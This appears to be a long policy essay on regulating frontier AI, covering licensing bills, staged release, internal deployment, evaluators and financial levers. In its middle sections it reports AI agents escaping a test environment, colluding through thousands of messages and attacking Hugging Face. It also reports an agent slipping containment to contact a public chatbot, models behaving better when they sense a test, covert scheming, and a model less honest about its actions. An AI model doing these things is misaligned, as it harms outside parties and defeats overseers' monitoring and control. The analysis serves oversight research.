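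$$p<\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{\$1\text{ trillion}}=0.02.$$

A 2 percent chance is 200 times the NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor core, and the test allows more danger when the model is more useful. An upper limit on risk like Britain's for nuclear plants, even a rough one, would strengthen the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model, because a judge would have to approve. That protects a company from officials with a grudge, but it could delay action while a model is doing harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told his followers that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would also allow a model to be stopped only if the danger is imminent. Evaluators who find that a model could probably help build a biological weapon may not know of anyone planning to use it that way, so a court could reasonably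 refuse to act. Amodei's November outline deals with this better than his company's draft from six weeks earlier, because it would let the government block a model based on its test results.

Hazard levels would give everyone a common scale, but they are harder to assign to AI models than to nuclear sites. The Energy Department can sort a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. An AI model's level would depend on what the model can do, and testers keep finding new abilities after release. Six months may be enough to agree on the levels but not to develop reliable tests for placing models in them.

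Other proposals in Congress are narrower. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Her framework would require developers to report incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The same survey describes Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write rules for organisations that use AI agents. Such rules could limit the damage from a bad model but wouldn't keep it off the market.

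Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think all of this is too weak. They want to outlaw the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Their bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research. Existing models arguably do that already, so a court would have to decide which ones the ban covers.

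### Laws already passed

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and tell the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold of $10^{25}$ calculations in training. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, examining a model and, if necessary, having it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

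China comes closest to licensing. A company must file a generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the internet regulator before the public can use it. The pass marks in a national standard include acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions, and refusals of at least 95 percent of the questions the model ought to refuse. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. This shows that a government can set numerical tests for AI models before release when it can list what it objects to, which in China is largely political content. China's system offers little evidence about testing for dangers that nobody can list, and its rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

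American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Illinois went further in SB 315, which differs from the other two laws mainly by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. California has since added SB 813, which creates a framework for outside organisations to assess models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

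California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training to release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Legislators still have to turn these into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills usually failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices passed.

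The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, using internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it gives the government no power to stop a release.

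Congress may not replace it soon, even though Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (80,000 Hours, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

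Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while the new one would override only weaker state laws. Companies would prefer a single set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. But a single federal rule would end the experiments that Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from.

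### Capture and competition

The companies know the most about frontier AI, so any regulator will need their help, and they may use that role to weaken the rules. Anthropic wrote a bill to regulate itself, with a high threshold for blocking a model. In September a group of organisations responded to the general worry about company influence in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. This is a sensible division of labour, but the government would need staff who can tell a good standard from a bad one, and the NRC's staff losses show how quickly an agency can lose such people.

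Private evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developers they evaluate also pay them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the 2008 crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on an evaluation's outcome, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee itself. Lorica prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, an independent organisation with a long history of testing how products fail.

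Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body, and Sunstein is also considering charging AI companies to fund his commission. Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. The NRC charges the companies it regulates, but they can't pick their reviewers or withhold payment after a bad result.

Politicians can also capture a regulator. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but nobody outside the government can check without published criteria. Sunstein would like an independent commission but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow one. His fallback is for the president to promise publicly not to fire commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce that promise. A right to appeal to a judge,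 as in the FRONTIER Act, offers more protection.

Licensing could also keep new companies out of the market. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from the tests a regulator demands, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with three tiers of requirements. Any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Only companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must undergo annual audits. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must hire a verifier.

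This spares newcomers most of the cost, but a small company could build a dangerous model without an independent review. Efficient methods and later tuning can also produce a capable model that stays under a computing threshold, so De Mooy would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A short, publicly funded government test for any model that appears unusually capable would provide the missing review without burdening every small developer.

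### False assurance and models from elsewhere

A review can do harm if people trust its result too much. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a review catches 70 of them. If people use the remaining models as they would have without the review, the harm falls by 70 percent. But if government approval leads people to use AI more than about three and a third times as much, or to give it correspondingly more control, the 30 missed models will do more harm than all 100 would have done without the review.

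The secret American review encourages this mistake, because a company can announce that its model completed the review without customers knowing what the government tested. Since the order concerns cyberattacks, a pass may provide no evidence about the risk from biological weapons. A useful approval would list the dangers reviewers looked for and the model version they tested, and would expire when the company made a major change to the model.

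Politico, as cited by Semafor, reported that the White House review would cover only the most advanced products of American companies. Foreign developers could therefore still publish model weights without US review. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about three months behind the frontier, so a 30-day review would still leave an American company about two thirds of its lead over them.

Governments can regulate some foreign companies by setting rules for those that do business in their markets. The EU's duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, and in November Australia announced plans for a regulator with powers over every frontier AI company that operates there. Those plans followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei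 would also tighten controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that American rules don't give Chinese developers the lead.

Strict rules don't always drive an industry away. European countries once demanded less evidence for new drugs than the United States did, and Carpenter and Ezell report that those countries moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse. But European regulators could stop pharmacies from selling an unapproved drug, and nobody has that kind of control over an AI model that people have already downloaded.

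## Staged release and continuous supervision of frontier AI

While Congress debates who should be able to block an AI model, AI companies already stage their own releases. They give a new model to a few customers first and withhold some of its abilities from the rest. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI tests its models against capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

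A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed a pause in training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

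| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI stops internal work with Astra that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level |
| 3 September | Selected organisations get Astra, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days |

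Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra's first customers came from Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. They could use the model for common defensive tasks but not to develop attacks, according to Fortune (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to offer those to more defenders later.

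A few days with selected customers reveal far less than the year of flying that the FAA normally required between ETOPS limits. OpenAI's limits on what customers can do with Astra last longer and probably matter more, but they depend partly on the model refusing bad requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at the new rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

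$$1-0.915^{10}\approx0.59.$$

Similar attempts tend to fail together, and OpenAI runs separate filters and monitors risky accounts, so the real chance of eventual success may be much lower. Still, a per-request refusal rate overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying.

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also restricted access to Mythos 5 in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale. A company that chooses its customers doesn't have to rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse by the public, but it does depend on each customer's security. Restricting access also gives a few large organisations a tool that their smaller competitors can't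 buy.

### Who sets the thresholds

OpenAI writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A power company with similar authority would set its own limit for core damage and certify that its reactor met it.

Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that all set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. The developers mostly expressed an intention to explore outside oversight.

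A company can also change its policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in the third version, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

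A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the exception applies when developers are in a close race, as the leading ones usually are, and that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Companies still slow down. OpenAI has paused training several times since July. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complains that it lost ground to competitors by pausing, without knowing whether they were taking similar precautions.

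Hours after Amodei published his proposals on 30 November, OpenAI suggested that all developers share the same thresholds. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before its model crossed a threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

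The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could make the thresholds comparable, but the companies it is meant to restrain would be its founders.

### When the test is the accident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could perform cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the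 attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, as Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time.

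Other developers had accidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Frenkel and colleagues report similar admissions from Google and Meta. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), a claim no court has yet tested.

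A permit for public release would come too late to prevent accidents like these, and it wouldn't cover new tests of a model already on sale. Such tests can be more dangerous than ordinary use because testers often turn safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike test pilots, who agree to fly an unproven aircraft, Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take on any risk from the test.

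The known harm so far is far below the threshold for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The accidents were also partly failures of containment, which engineers can improve. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of containment. But after OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, an agent in training still found a gap on 20 September and sent questions to a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

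### Use inside the company

Between testing and release, a company's own staff start using the model. Stix and colleagues call this internal deployment and expect it to become more common, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. They mainly fear that such a model could secretly work against its developers while helping to build its successors, and that one company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

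Some risks of a frontier model appear only when people use it for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that employees saw while using a model built for very long tasks, which earlier tests hadn't caught. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and let some employees use the model again. The staged release worked here only because employees noticed the failures and the company acted on them.

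Stix and colleagues looked for precedents mainly in industries where mistakes can spread quickly and irreversibly, such as work with pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. American law regulates these long before anyone sells a product. A laboratory must register with the government before it can keep anthrax bacteria, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. A chemical company can make small amounts of a new substance for research under a qualified supervisor, but must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before it starts commercial production. A pesticide maker usually needs an experimental permit to test a new product on more than 10 acres.

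These rules get stricter as the possible spread increases. An AI regulator could copy that by leaving small, isolated experiments alone and requiring permission before a highly capable agent gets access to outside networks. The AI rule would be harder to enforce than the pesticide rule, because an inspector can measure a field but may miss a gap in a company's network.

Stix and colleagues address their own proposals to the companies. A company would test whether a model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, before using the model internally. Staff would get different levels of access according to need. One team would supervise daily use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. The company would also tell selected government agencies what the model can do and prepare emergency plans with them. In return, the government might help with energy supplies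 or security.

Existing law may already cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. But companies can read their duties more narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.

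### Why a clean test can mislead

A regulator that supervised tests as well as releases would still have to interpret the results, and some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since.

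Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a joint experiment in 2025, training against scheming cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

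A small change to the 3/n rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. When it doesn't recognise a test, it misbehaves at the same rate, $m$, as in real use. If all of $n$ independent tests are clean, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is

$$m\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure and detects none of them as tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate in real use is about 0.3 percent. If it detects nine in ten, only 100 of the tests are informative, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. If it detects all of them, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

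After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests would get the same score, and the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

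Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan. This monitoring is one of Astra's main safeguards, yet Pachocki acknowledged in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it wants the first shared threshold to focus on monitoring.

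Tests can still catch a badly behaved model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. A bad result in such tests is more trustworthy than a good one, because there is little reason for a model to appear worse behaved than it is.

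### Safety cases before training continues

Engineers on other dangerous projects have to make the case that a system is safe before they go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a similar requirement for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. No frontier run could continue without structured safety documents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

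卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* summarises OpenAI's guidelines for safety in AI training. The guidelines require documents covering how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't respond to a serious alert in time, training stops automatically.

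The dissenting report is a good answer to Leveson's complaint that people who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The vetoes are weaker, because everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when training stops.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking how developers write safety cases for frontier AI. Training makes a safety case harder to write because the final model doesn't exist when the run begins. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on containment and monitoring, and the company has to revise it as the model learns.

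OpenAI said on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its own staff write the safety cases and the dissents, and its guidelines would let auditors see enough to check them. Reviewers need the training data, test results, security designs and unaltered records of what the agents did. Britain's nuclear regulator can reject a safety case, but no one outside OpenAI can reject one of the company's.

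### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. An evaluator with that access could follow up a suspicious result by reading internal messages or asking the engineer who ran the test.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. It agreed to give METR's staff office space, company hardware and internal tools, and told employees to share information with them, except on a few topics such as model architectures (Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

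OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come mainly from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | First task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
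| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers much less than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also lets assessors ask to speak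 to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Zvi's more serious criticism is that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Hugging Face attack came after managers had dismissed warnings about monitoring, and a study of one training run might never uncover such a decision.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outsiders. In September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and denies firing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, the firings give their former colleagues a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

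The pilots still have value. OpenAI can remove confidential material from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the limits affected its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under. But few organisations can do this work, and some have commercial ties to the companies. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The companies can also decline to renew any of these agreements.

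### Supervisors who stay

A government could instead assign its own supervisors to each developer permanently. Bank supervision is a closer model than the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants, because most of the evidence about an AI developer is in documents and data rather than physical equipment. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank groups. They read daily and weekly reports, met managers regularly and investigated anything that looked wrong. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, and banks have to keep business conversations on company systems so that officials can read them later.

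AI supervisors would need similar access to safety tests, agent records, monitoring alerts and staff. They could do most of their work remotely but might have to visit the company to examine model weights securely. They would start by checking how the company manages risk. If they had doubts, they would repeat a test that gave a surprising result or look at training data. They would also need the power to stop a test or delay a model's use. The legal scholar Peter Wills would let them order a company to change or reverse a deployment.

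Placing a team the size of the Federal Reserve's supervisory teams at each of six developers would take 90 to 120 people. That is a small number for a government but a large share of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models. Recruits could come from government AI institutes, the non-profits now working inside the companies, and former employees of the developers. Fees from the developers could pay for better salaries. As of early December 2026, this kind of supervision hadn't begun at any frontier developer.

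Capture is a greater risk with supervisors than with inspectors who follow a checklist, because supervisors have more freedom to be lenient. Rotating supervisors regularly helps, as it does at reactors, but each new supervisor then has to learn the company from scratch.

Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

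AI supervisors would have even less time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so someone reading weekly reports might not have learned of it until it was over. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, its staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. A government supervisor who received the same alerts could check that staff followed this rule.

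## Public money, liability and local consent as levers on AI developers

American law doesn't yet let the government put permanent supervisors inside an AI company, so the government needs some other hold over developers. With reactors, that hold is often money. The Energy Department is paying up to half the cost of TerraPower's plant, so TerraPower has to keep the department satisfied. The largest AI companies pay for their own buildings, so the government doesn't have that hold over them.

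### Too little public money to matter

Public funding is tiny compared with technology companies' capital investments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies.

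| Source of money | Amount | Compared with $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies' AI research, mid-2020s | Roughly $3 billion a year | 0.4% |
| EU fund for very large AI computing centres, announced in 2025 | €20 billion over several years | About 3% |
| Target that a bipartisan group of US senators proposed in 2024 | At least $32 billion a year | 4% |

A company accepts a condition on a subsidy only if the money is worth more than complying would cost. The federal government's share of the Kemmerer reactor, about $2 billion, would cover one day of these four companies' combined investment, so no developer would delay a model by a month for a subsidy of that size.

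The companies may need more help later. In the first nine months of 2026, five of them invested $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. CNA's *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026) reports that this was the first time that had happened in records going back to 2011. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. A government that rescued AI companies in a crash could demand a lot in return, but it would do better to settle its safety conditions beforehand than to write them in a hurry.

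The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and barred recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. That condition is far-reaching, but it binds chipmakers, not the companies that train models. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. Virginia gave up $928 million this way in the 2023 fiscal year. Crowell & Moring report that a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would make tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could add safety testing to those standards. If only one state required it, developers could build in another state.

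### What governments control

Governments also control several things that AI companies can't easily buy elsewhere. They have rarely used that control to make models safer.

| What the government controls | Conditions so far | Do they concern model safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Power connections | Texas requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut demand in a grid emergency | No |
| Federal land | A January 2025 order by President Biden asked for security standards and evaluations of the models' national-security risks | Yes, but President Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
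| Building and environmental permits | Limits on size, noise, water and emissions | No |
| Chip exports | A January 2025 US rule tied some large foreign purchases to secure storage of model weights | Partly, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply |
| Public contracts | US agencies must test AI before using it for high-impact decisions | Yes, but only for the agency's own use |
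| Publicly owned computing | Britain gives its AI Security Institute priority access | It helps evaluators but puts no condition on developers |

The land order was the most direct attempt. A company that wanted a federal site would have had to accept checks on what it trained there, but a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

A power connection would give a government more leverage, because a large data centre can't run without one and may wait years for it. But electricity regulators deal with prices and reliability, and they have no staff who can assess an AI model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. The orders concern access to the grid and who pays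 for it. The main bill in Congress also concerns these issues, and would protect other customers from data centres' energy costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November.

American chip rules depend mostly on who the buyer is. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Neither decision depended on how carefully the buyer tests its models. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and enforcing a safety condition would require that kind of check.

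A government can also use public contracts to press a developer to remove limits on how its models are used. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The contract, worth up to $200 million, was also small for a company that earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

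Publicly owned computing is smaller still. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced chips, while xAI had around 200,000 in Memphis in 2025. Isambard can help independent researchers test models, but no leading developer needs it.

### Paying for computers during a pause

Private money also puts pressure on AI developers. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report of 29 September, describes Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. For about 80 percent of that, it either can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the computers.

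| Partner | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Mostly not |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |

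The public version followed on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Estimates differ mainly because some include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel.

A Common Dreams opinion piece argues that these contracts are a powerful incentive against any pause, even one the company's own safety researchers recommend. A rough calculation suggests that the strength of this incentive depends on how long the pause lasts. The first four rows of the table total about $414 billion, or $3.4 billion a month under the simplifying assumption that it is spread evenly over ten years. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month, and about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments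 at the end of June. During a pause in training, the company can also keep selling its existing models and use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

Anthropic can therefore afford a short pause. It has already delayed training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A long pause would be riskier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice. The draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. After six months without a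 new model, Anthropic could be losing customers while its computing bills stayed the same.

Anthropic's models may be easy to withdraw, but its finances are becoming as inflexible as a nuclear reactor's. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards plan for this. Before a launch is approved, the finance chief would work out what a 90-day delay would cost, and the board would decide who can order a pause and who can override it. Anthropic's computing commitments over 90 days would be about $10 billion.

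The Common Dreams piece argues that Congress should go further and create a power to pause that no computing contract can override. That would protect the developer, but someone would still have to pay for the data centre. If the contract suspended payments during an official pause, Google or Amazon would bear the loss and would charge more in advance for the risk. The higher charge is probably worth it, because the company deciding whether a model is dangerous would have less to lose by admitting that it is. Each developer would also lose fewer customers if the order covered all of them. Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the whole industry does.

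### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can influence even companies that want nothing from the state. In most American cases, a victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though few tugs carried one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force too, because a court can use them to decide what care was reasonable.

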